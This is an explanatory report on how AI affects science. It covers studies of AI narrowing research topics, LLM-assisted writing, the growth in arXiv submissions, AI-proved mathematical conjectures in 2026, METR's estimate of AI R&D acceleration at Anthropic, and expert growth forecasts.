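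Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study, but their comparison doesn't establish this. They compared equal-sized sets of AI papers and other papers, not science before and after AI. Suppose a field has 1,000 papers on 100 topics, and scientists then use AI to write 50 more papers on ten of those topics. The AI papers cover only ten topics, but the field still covers 100. The field would narrow only if the scientists gave up other topics to write the AI papers.

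The 22 per cent fall, which Hao and colleagues describe as less engagement among scientists, is in citations between papers that cite the same earlier work, not in conversations or collaborations. Ten papers that cite the same work form 45 pairs that a citation could link. If nine of those pairs are linked when the earlier work is a typical paper, about seven are linked when it is an AI paper.

Hao and colleagues interpret this pattern as "lonely crowds", in which many researchers gather around a popular result but ignore one another. But they also found that the papers citing an AI paper cover a slightly wider range of topics (3.46 per cent) than those citing an ordinary one. A geologist and a cardiologist who use the same image-recognition method have no reason to cite each other, so some of the missing citations may result from a method being used in unrelated fields.

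### Who uses AI, and which AI

Prolific scientists would be overrepresented among AI users even if AI had no effect on them. If every paper had a 0.75 per cent chance of using AI, the chance of having written at least one AI paper would be 7 per cent for a scientist with ten papers and 53 per cent for one with a hundred. The threefold difference in output therefore doesn't show how much AI would raise an average scientist's output. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but those scientists could still have differed in ambition, funding and technical training. Hao and colleagues accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

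"AI" also covers very different tools. Among the most common methods in the sample were support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, which dates from 1901 and summarises many measurements in a few. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, became common only in the last two or three years of the 45-year period. Hao and colleagues report similar patterns in those years but call that analysis preliminary. Their method doesn't detect AI use when, for example, a biologist asks a chatbot for help with code and doesn't mention it in the abstract. The study is therefore mainly about AI as a specialised method of analysing data.

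Two other large studies of AI as a research method have mixed findings. One of them, *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026), analysed about 227 million scholarly works and also found AI-based research concentrated in fewer topics. AI-based research attracted more citations and, outside some of the physical sciences and engineering, more retractions. The study used the same database as Hao and colleagues, so their findings are not fully independent.

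*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) examines individual papers rather than the range of topics they cover together. Among more than a million publications, those using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth on measures that combine novelty with citations. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best at combining earlier ideas in unusual ways, while papers that adapted AI to a particular problem were relatively better at introducing new concepts.

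Both findings can be true. A hundred papers that each apply the same kind of AI to a different disease may all be unusual combinations for medicine, yet resemble one another. Papers may also get high novelty scores simply for using AI in a field where few people have used it, and their citations may partly reflect fashion.

### Working where the data are

Hao and colleagues examined why AI users cluster. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority explained almost nothing, but the availability of data seemed to matter a great deal. This is a case of the streetlight effect, named after the joke about a man who searches for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there.

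The availability of data can redirect research even when nobody thinks the questions with the most data are the most important. Hao and colleagues expect questions about the origins of natural phenomena to get less attention, because the data for them are necessarily scarce. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, a 2024 experiment, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues had people search for the most valuable of several hidden options. Showing them the value of a good but not outstanding option could leave them worse off than showing them nothing, because they settled for it instead of exploring further.

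New data can also change which topics are easy to study. AlphaFold2's free predictions made it easier to study proteins whose structures nobody had solved, which may be why researchers who used the predictions spread out across more topics.

### Language models and the number of papers

Language models changed a different part of research, the writing, because almost any scientist can use one for it. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To estimate which abstracts had help from a language model, they compared word patterns in older abstracts with those in GPT-3.5 rewrites. They then followed authors before and after their first paper flagged as having such help, alongside similar authors who had none.

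Output rose by 36 per cent on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53 per cent on bioRxiv (biology) and 60 per cent on SSRN (mainly social science and law). The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43 to 89 per cent, compared with 24 to 46 per cent for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This suggests that much of the benefit came from making it easier to write in English.

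The size of the increase is uncertain. The detector is more likely to flag authors in months when they post many papers, so their apparent adoption date may coincide with a burst of work that would have happened anyway. The models in use at the time were also far weaker than those of late 2026.

Kusumegi and colleagues found that polished writing had stopped being a sign of good work. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference for papers written without AI, but a lower chance for papers written with it.

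Their evidence on reading is more encouraging. In February 2023, Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its Bing search engine. People who reached arXiv through Bing then opened books 26 per cent more often, and chose more recent and less-cited papers, compared with people arriving from Google. Because individual scientists did not choose the release date, this is better evidence of a causal effect than the comparison of adopters with non-adopters. Adopters' reference lists changed in a similar way, though only slightly. So language models do not seem to have pushed scientists towards reading a small set of famous papers.

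### Forty thousand submissions a month

ArXiv's monthly counts show how quickly the number of papers has grown. The September figures for 2016, 2024 and 2026 are from Boboris (2026), *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The September 2025 figure is from a Polish news report by RMF24, *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*

| Month | Submissions | Average yearly growth since the row above |
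|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2025 | 26,646 | 30% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 51% |

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions. Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Volunteer moderators had been seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope" and, as Gault (2026) reports, more "salami papers", which split one study into several articles. A fairly small group of authors submitted many of the weak papers.

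Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October is a day longer than September, and the daily average rose by only about 1 per cent. One month is too short to judge the cap, which affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers.

These counts don't measure how much faster science is moving. Suppose monthly submissions doubled from 20,000 to 40,000 while the share that added something useful fell from 50 to 30 per cent. The number of useful papers would have risen by only 20 per cent, from 10,000 to 12,000. Nobody has measured the real shares. The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) argues that much of the increase may be real, because a researcher with AI tools and automated experiments can now get from a question to a result in days. On that view,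 the limit ties the pace of published science to the time volunteers can spare.

The surge is also uneven. Submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, while total submissions roughly doubled. In theoretical high-energy physics, the January total rose 13 per cent in 2026, from 544 to 617, counting papers by their original date. In *Looks Like it is Happening…*, the mathematician Peter Woit at first thought that the field's submissions had nearly doubled in early 2026, because the search had counted papers by the date of their latest revision.

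### Has research narrowed since 2022?

If language models were making science as a whole more uniform, the topics of ordinary papers should have become more alike after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. To test this, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, measured how far pairs of papers differed in their words and scientific terms, using 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025.

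The average difference stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began long before 2022 and, if anything, has slowed slightly since 2021. In the health and life sciences, it fell faster after 2022, but standard wording appears to explain much of this apparent effect of language models. Bekkerman and colleagues found that many of the shared phrases were standard statements about licences, data and author contributions. Removing 105 of these statements brought the trend much closer to those in physics and mathematics.

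The result is good evidence against a large, general narrowing by 2025, but it could miss a smaller one. This is because two papers picked at random have almost nothing in common to begin with, and the average includes everyone who doesn't use AI.

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, found that individual scientists had broadened their research. They followed 775,323 authors, mostly in biomedicine. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4 per cent in 2022 to 35.5 per cent in 2025, well above the earlier trend. Authors whose writing showed the strongest signs of AI were already more likely to try new fields before 2022, and the gap then widened. Simply comparing AI users with others would therefore overstate AI's effect.

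A field can cover fewer topics even when each of its scientists studies more of them. Suppose ten scientists each study a different topic, and then all switch to the same three. Each now studies three times as many topics, but the group has gone from ten topics to three. Zheng and colleagues checked for this narrowing and found instead that papers in the major fields had become less concentrated in a few topics.

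Evidence from grant proposals suggests that AI use narrows the range of research ideas. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, examined applications from two American universities to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), along with all the grants the two agencies awarded from 2021 to 2025. They compared proposals by the same investigator so that lasting differences between people would not affect the result. Going from low to high use of a language model moved an award about 5 percentile points closer to recently funded work at the NSF, and about 4 points closer at the NIH.

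AI's writing style probably doesn't explain why proposals that used it more heavily were less distinctive. When Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, the abstracts' measured distinctiveness hardly changed. But investigators may rely more on AI for routine proposals than for daring ones, in which case AI use would be a sign of a conventional project rather than its cause. At the NIH, heavier use was also associated with a success rate about 4 percentage points higher and about 5 per cent more papers, but no clear increase in highly cited ones. If this pattern continued, applicants would have a reason to stay close to what the agency already funds.

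A narrowing could also take a few years to appear. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), a study of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science, reports that language models at first widened the range of medical research and later narrowed it, plausibly by drawing research towards topics with plenty of data. Papers reporting only positive results also became more common. Negative results are useful because they help other researchers avoid approaches that don't work.

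In these studies, research that uses AI as a method is narrower than other research, and AI-assisted grant proposals are somewhat more conventional, but there is little sign so far that language models have narrowed science as a whole.

### Experiments on ideas

People who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, but experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning AI at random. In an early example from 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had 293 people write very short stories. Writers who could see up to five AI-generated ideas produced stories that judges rated about 8 per cent more novel than those written without AI, but their stories were also more alike.

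In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed five experiments on practical inventions and everyday problems and found the same pattern. The ideas of people who used ChatGPT were significantly less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons. When the task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, only 6 per cent of the ChatGPT group's ideas were unique, compared with 100 per cent in the comparison group. Nine people working separately gave their toys the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

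Variety matters in research because one success can make up for many failures. If a hundred teams try unrelated ideas, each with a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if they all try the same idea. The experiments probably exaggerate the risk of losing variety in science, because volunteers with a few minutes and the same chatbot differ less from one another than laboratories with their own data, equipment and rivalries.

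People's ideas may also remain more alike after they stop using AI, or at least the benefits of using it may fade. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2025), Kumar and colleagues gave 1,100 people creative tasks with or without a language model. The model often helped while people were using it, but in a final round without it, those who had used it earlier tended to do worse than those who hadn't.

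Experiments with real research ideas are rarer. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than a hundred researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. Some wrote research proposals, and others judged these alongside AI-generated proposals without knowing which were which. The judges gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the researchers' ideas. But of 4,000 ideas the AI generated on a topic, only about 200 were distinct.

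The same three researchers then tested whether the ideas worked. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 experts each spent more than a hundred hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper on the results. When other experts reviewed these papers, scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

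The sample was small, all the projects came from one field, and later systems have far surpassed the 2024 model that generated the ideas, so the result is weak evidence about what AI can propose now. It is better evidence that judges overrated the AI's ideas when they saw only a written plan. Kusumegi and colleagues found something similar in preprints, where fluent writing no longer indicated a strong paper.

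### From papers to technologies

Both the experiments and the studies of publications find that AI can help each user while making users' work more alike. The experiments show that AI can cause this in small, artificial tasks. The publication studies cover real science, but they cannot cleanly separate AI's effect from differences in the people and projects that use it.

Even if AI use does narrow research, the effect might not last. Researchers could use up the easy discoveries in data-rich areas and then collect data elsewhere, and Gans's model predicts that AI able to bridge wider gaps in knowledge would lead them to explore further from existing work again. Other forces would reinforce the narrowing, because scientists who use AI become project leaders sooner and so choose more of the next generation's topics, and their work adds data to areas that already have plenty. Hao and colleagues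 found that AI papers covered a narrower range of topics in several eras of AI, which suggests that the pattern persists, but each era brought new tools and new users. The finding also does not show that early clustering in a field led to fewer lines of research there later.

The link between research topics and the technologies people use is even weaker. Engineers may need only one of a hundred papers on a subject, and some narrow research turns a known idea into a reliable product. A field could therefore lose topics without losing any technology that people would have adopted, or it could lose a single topic that would have led to an important technology.

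Neither the experiments nor the publication studies follow ideas through to technologies that people use. Most of the experiments end with a list, a story or a proposal, and even the 43 executed projects ended as short papers. The publication studies count texts and citations. To find out whether AI has changed which technologies people get, researchers would have to trace comparable projects with and without AI through patents, trials and products, and count the ones that people use. That would take more than a decade for medicines, and language models have been widely used for only four years.

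## What AI systems had discovered and accelerated by late 2026

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so it should be among the easiest fields for AI to speed up. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved several of the field's most famous open problems. Mathematics is therefore an early test of whether AI helps people find sooner what they were already looking for or takes a field in a new direction. The relevant evidence includes who posed each problem, where the ideas in the proof came from and what further work the proof has led to.

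### Fluids that blow up

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a version of the problem that the prize rules allow. About 10,000 AI agents, programs that pursue a task on their own, found the proof in 88 hours. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours.

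The agents were autonomous, but people set their task in some detail. OpenAI staff assigned some groups of agents the versions of the problem that required proving that flows always stay smooth, and others the versions that required disproving it. They also suggested easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no resistance to flow. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found that Euler flows can blow up without any outside force.

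Even the timing depended on people. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began the work on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* traces the rumours to unpublished work on the Euler equations by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and a dispute over credit followed.

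Buckmaster and Alpöge had used AI heavily, but they started from a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, explained the method on Mastodon. Mathematicians add small, rapid ripples to a flow, and the slower motion amplifies them until they dominate. They then add still smaller ripples and repeat the process. Earlier versions of the method had needed an outside force that was not perfectly smooth.

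On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that Navier–Stokes flows can blow up with no outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao describes their strategy as among those experts expected to work. A computer first builds an approximate flow that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales. A rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution exists near it.

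Other people were working toward similar results. Tao (2026) noted that three other researchers had independently released a promising candidate for Euler blow-up in September. They found it with a neural network, but otherwise used AI mainly for side tasks such as reviewing the literature. They had not yet proved that the candidate works. The fluid results therefore look close to pure acceleration, though nobody knows how long people would have taken without AI.

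### Waves in every dimension

In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge conjectured that waves can focus extremely sharply only for brief moments. Three mathematicians proved this "local smoothing conjecture" in two dimensions in 2019, and OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026.

UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* lists two other famous conjectures that follow from it, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. Stein's conjecture concerns how waves combine. The Kakeya conjecture concerns shapes that have room for a needle pointing in every direction. Such a shape can have zero volume, but according to the conjecture it must have the full dimension of the space around it. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

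According to the technology reporter 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, the key to the proof was a new auxiliary equation, which the model constructed to help study the original one. People had been working up from special cases, while the AI proved the strongest statement and obtained the others as consequences. All the problems were old, but the AI solved them in a different order than people had been, which is redirection on a small scale.

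### A way around the experts' programme

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof by an internal Claude model of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. OpenAI released its own proof later that day. The conjecture concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that each formula has more than six billion terms for a 13-by-13 table. There is a fast shortcut for the determinant, and Valiant conjectured that there is none for the permanent.

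In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the result. For an n-by-n table, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as:

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

Here c is a positive constant. A fast method would need at most about n^k steps for some fixed k, and n^k equals 2^(k × log n). However large k is, the exponent in Anthropic's formula exceeds k × log n once n is large enough, so no fast method exists.

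The conjecture is an algebraic analogue of P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni had designed a research programme, Geometric Complexity Theory, to attack P versus NP by first separating the permanent from the determinant. Anthropic's proof uses essentially none of the programme's algebraic geometry. It splits the problem into two cases and handles one of them by diagonalisation. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, calls this technique "the oldest trick in the book" in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). He thought the two companies' proofs looked similar.

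Someone extrapolating from earlier research might have predicted the theorem, but probably not how it was proved. Fortnow could not say what will happen to Geometric Complexity Theory. If young researchers now learn the new technique instead, the proof will have changed the field's direction by answering a question its researchers were already working on.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the points where a particular function equals zero lie on one line, apart from some that mathematicians already understand. If it is true, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day.

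Earlier AI results were partial. Mathematicians had been able to prove that at least 41.6 per cent of these points were on the line, and an unreleased version of Claude raised that figure to at least 67.2 per cent. Anthropic said the result drew on decades of earlier research. In October an OpenAI model proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, recognised many of the ideas in that proof as ones people had toyed with but never put together. At first glance, the ideas in the full proof seemed completely different to him.

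Tao's first impression was that the full proof relies on the Langlands programme, a network of links between number theory and other areas developed since the 1960s. A proof that relies on existing theories can still combine them in a way nobody had thought of, and it will take time to find out whether this one does. People have already cut the proof to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, but even a shorter Lean proof is not an explanation.

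Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* also describes a 900-page draft of a rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who wrote it without AI and had shared it with other mathematicians months before. If Masullo can fill the draft's substantial gaps, AI may have brought the proof forward by only months or a few years. If he can't, the gain could be decades.

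### New tools, old questions

People posed all four problems and many less famous ones. For example, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers in 2009. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson reports that an AI proved it.

OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems, relies on a mathematical code that people had not used before. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, called the code "alien craziness" in messages quoted in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Moshkovitz still thinks a more natural proof may exist, so the AI may have found one of several routes. The Czech site Root.cz, in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), reports that several of the late-November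 results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with more than two dimensions. If so, AI has produced a tool for further research as well as answers.

Some of the answers also contradicted what experts believed, including one about how fast a computer can multiply two large tables of numbers. When the tables double in width and height, the schoolbook method takes eight times as long. Many experts were confident that the best possible method would take only about four times as long. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved the true figure is about 4.8, so researchers who had spent years trying to reach four can now stop.

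AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. Hundreds of papers had used it to argue that much faster methods for other problems could not exist, so researchers now have reason to look for some of those methods. This is the clearest case of AI changing what is worth studying, although the practical effect may be small. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm will never beat the software people already use for such puzzles.

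OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that a result from May, on how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart, has already inspired further work. This is the company's own account. Most of the autumn's proofs are too recent for anyone to have built much on them.

Mathematicians disagree about where this leads. In the same November post, Fortnow wrote that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI "won't come up with on its own". After the proof of VP ≠ VNP, he still considered P versus NP far out of reach, while Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof was not far off. Aaronson also compared the autumn's results to the first use of the microscope, which would make AI an invention of a method of invention. Defector warned that because mathematicians have traditionally come up with new conjectures while struggling with old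 ones, AI that removes the struggle could use up good problems faster than people replace them.

So far, AI has mostly sped up work on an agenda that people had set, though it has also introduced new methods. There is very little evidence about whether AI can pose important questions itself, because the companies had their systems work on questions people had already asked.

### What the successes leave out

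On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems. Fortnow (2026) writes in *Open No More* that the AI solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it was given. If those 372 are the successes, it must have attempted more than 3,700. A list of solved problems can't show what the others have in common. The unsolved problems may need ideas unlike anything in the AI's training, or they may just be harder. OpenAI's mathematical advisory panel has recommended that AI companies publish information on how they select tasks.

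A record made up of famous problems will also tend to understate how much AI changes the direction of research. Suppose AI systems proved 50 old conjectures and 50 equally important theorems on subjects nobody had studied. Journalists would report the old conjectures, because mathematicians had already explained why they mattered, and few people would notice the other theorems.

The change in pace is harder to attribute to selection. By May 2025, a team had tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports small improvements on the best known solutions to 23 and ties on 36. An expert might have matched any one of these results in a few months. Sixteen months later, AI was solving problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. The systems and problems were different, so we can't calculate a growth rate from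 the two sets of results. But nobody extending the 2025 trend would have predicted the results of autumn 2026, which makes the change a discontinuity in mathematics as this report uses the term.

AI's discoveries have not yet produced a discontinuity in technology. One of OpenAI's November proofs gives a theoretically faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which phones, medical scanners and radar systems use to separate a signal into frequencies. For a signal with a million samples, the formulas suggest a speedup of about 4.5 times. But they leave out constant factors that could cancel the gain, so engineers will have to test whether the method is faster on real hardware.

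### A company developing AI twice as fast

Acceleration would matter most in AI research, since better AI could speed up everything else. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 on well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and results that are easy to score.

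The most precise figure comes from an index that combines many test scores for Anthropic's models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speed-up, and it attributes most of it to AI. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence for attributing it to AI.

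Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true of just over half the work and the rest took as long as before, the overall speed-up would be 1.9 times. The gap between the two figures could also arise because people overestimate how much AI helps them, or because the newest model had been available for only part of the year. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress. Readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains about in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

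Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say exactly how much.

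Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company meets if it observes or expects such a speed-up. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed from current ones. METR's Ajeya Cotra had already concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had crossed the policy's line for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by July.

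A doubling over one year at one company is good evidence of acceleration, but it could be either a one-off jump or the start of lasting faster growth. It also shows little about the direction of change, because an index reduces many abilities to one number. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

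### Where the work needs a laboratory

AI researchers run most of their experiments on computers, but most technology has to work in the physical world. In physics, for example, OpenAI announced in October that a model had proved that the equations of certain quantum theories are mathematically sound, but only experiments can show which of several sound theories describes nature.

Testing can account for much of the time it takes to develop a drug. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, and to design rentosertib, a molecule meant to act on that target. The company says this work took about 18 months. Testing in people began in 2021, and *Nature Medicine* published the results of a 71-patient trial in June 2025. The results were promising, but the trial lasted only 12 weeks and was too small to establish that the drug works. If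 AI had found the target and designed the molecule instantly, the results would have come only about 18 months sooner.

Robots can speed up some experiments. In 2023, Berkeley Lab reported that its automated laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 inorganic compounds it attempted in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued in 2024 that none of the products was a new material, partly because the software had misread how the atoms were arranged. Materials science has no automatic check as reliable as Lean, which can check millions of lines of proof in a day or so.

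These cases fit the AlphaFold2 evidence, in which a huge advance in predicting protein structures had no detectable effect on early drug research. They support the idea that AI has accelerated mathematics far more than medicine and materials, though there is no common unit for measuring the gap. Both cases predate the models of late 2026, so they are better evidence of how long physical work takes than of what the newest AI can contribute. Better AI could speed up medicine even if trials took as long as they do now, because only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If better choices of target and molecule raised that to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many new drugs.

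## What forecasters and surveyed experts expect

In surveys, AI researchers give substantial odds that advanced AI would speed up technological progress tenfold. Economists expect economic growth to rise by about a percentage point, even if AI surpasses people at most tasks. Hardly anyone has asked either group which technologies would come first.

### AI researchers on a tenfold speed-up

Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), they wrote in October to people who had published at six leading AI venues. Of the 18,459 with working addresses, 2,778 (15 per cent) replied, each answering a random selection of the questions.

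One question concerned a feedback loop. If AI does nearly all research and development, the argument goes, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. In less than five years, this could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster". The survey asked 299 people how likely this argument was to be broadly correct:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
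|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

The median answer is "about even chance", but three-quarters of respondents chose something else.

Another 298 researchers were asked to assume that AI can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to estimate the chance that the rate of global technological improvement would "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" as a result. The median estimate was 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. Since the factor of ten was only an example, some respondents may have had a smaller increase in mind.

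These medians were the same in 2016. In Grace's *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the results of a 2024 round were still to come.

The respondents know AI well, but few specialise in forecasting it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that only 7.6 per cent had thought "a great deal" about when AI would reach this level.

### Economists on growth

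For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected numerical forecasts of the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they invited 4,866 economists and AI specialists. Only 147 finished the survey, about 3 per cent, perhaps because it took eight hours on average. The final sample contained 69 economists and 52 "AI experts", who worked at AI companies or on AI policy. Karger and colleagues also surveyed 38 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

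Respondents estimated how likely each of three scenarios was to best describe AI's abilities in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous AI researchers do years of work in months or days. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance, a moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. The middle half of economists put the chance of the rapid scenario between 7 and 20 per cent.

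They then forecast the average yearly growth of output (GDP) and of total factor productivity, the usual measure of technology. These are the median forecasts for 2045–2049:

| | Output growth, all things considered | Output growth if AI progress is rapid | Typical range in the rapid case | Productivity growth in the rapid case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% | 2.5% |
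| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% | 2.2% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% | 2.5% |

The typical respondent saw a 10 per cent chance of growth below the range and a 10 per cent chance of growth above it.

American output has recently grown by about 2.4 per cent a year. The economists' forecast for the rapid case is a little below the average of about 4.1 per cent during the post-war boom from 1951 to 1973. No group's median is close to the 30 per cent a year that some writers on explosive growth consider possible. But there is a lot of uncertainty around the medians. The economists' pooled answers give a 10 per cent chance that growth exceeds 8.4 per cent in the rapid case.

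The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that electricity, cars and personal computers had all taken decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. In a separate 2025 Clark Center poll of leading American economists, most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much.

### Why the answers are so far apart

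American productivity now grows by about 1 per cent a year, so a tenfold speed-up would mean about 10 per cent. The economists forecast only 2.5 per cent in the rapid scenario. But the AI experts in the same survey gave the same figure, so the two surveys' results probably differ more because of their questions than because of their respondents' professions.

AI Impacts asked about AI that beats people at every task, whereas the rapid scenario requires AI to do so at only most tasks. In growth models with bottlenecks, the last few tasks can determine whether growth is modest or explosive. AI Impacts also asked about the thirty years after such AI arrives, while the forecasts for 2045–2049 cover a period 15 to 19 years after 2030. "Global technological improvement" has no agreed unit, so respondents could count advances that productivity statistics miss.

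The economists' survey may also have led respondents to forecast ordinary growth rates because it displayed historical data prominently. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied on that data too heavily.

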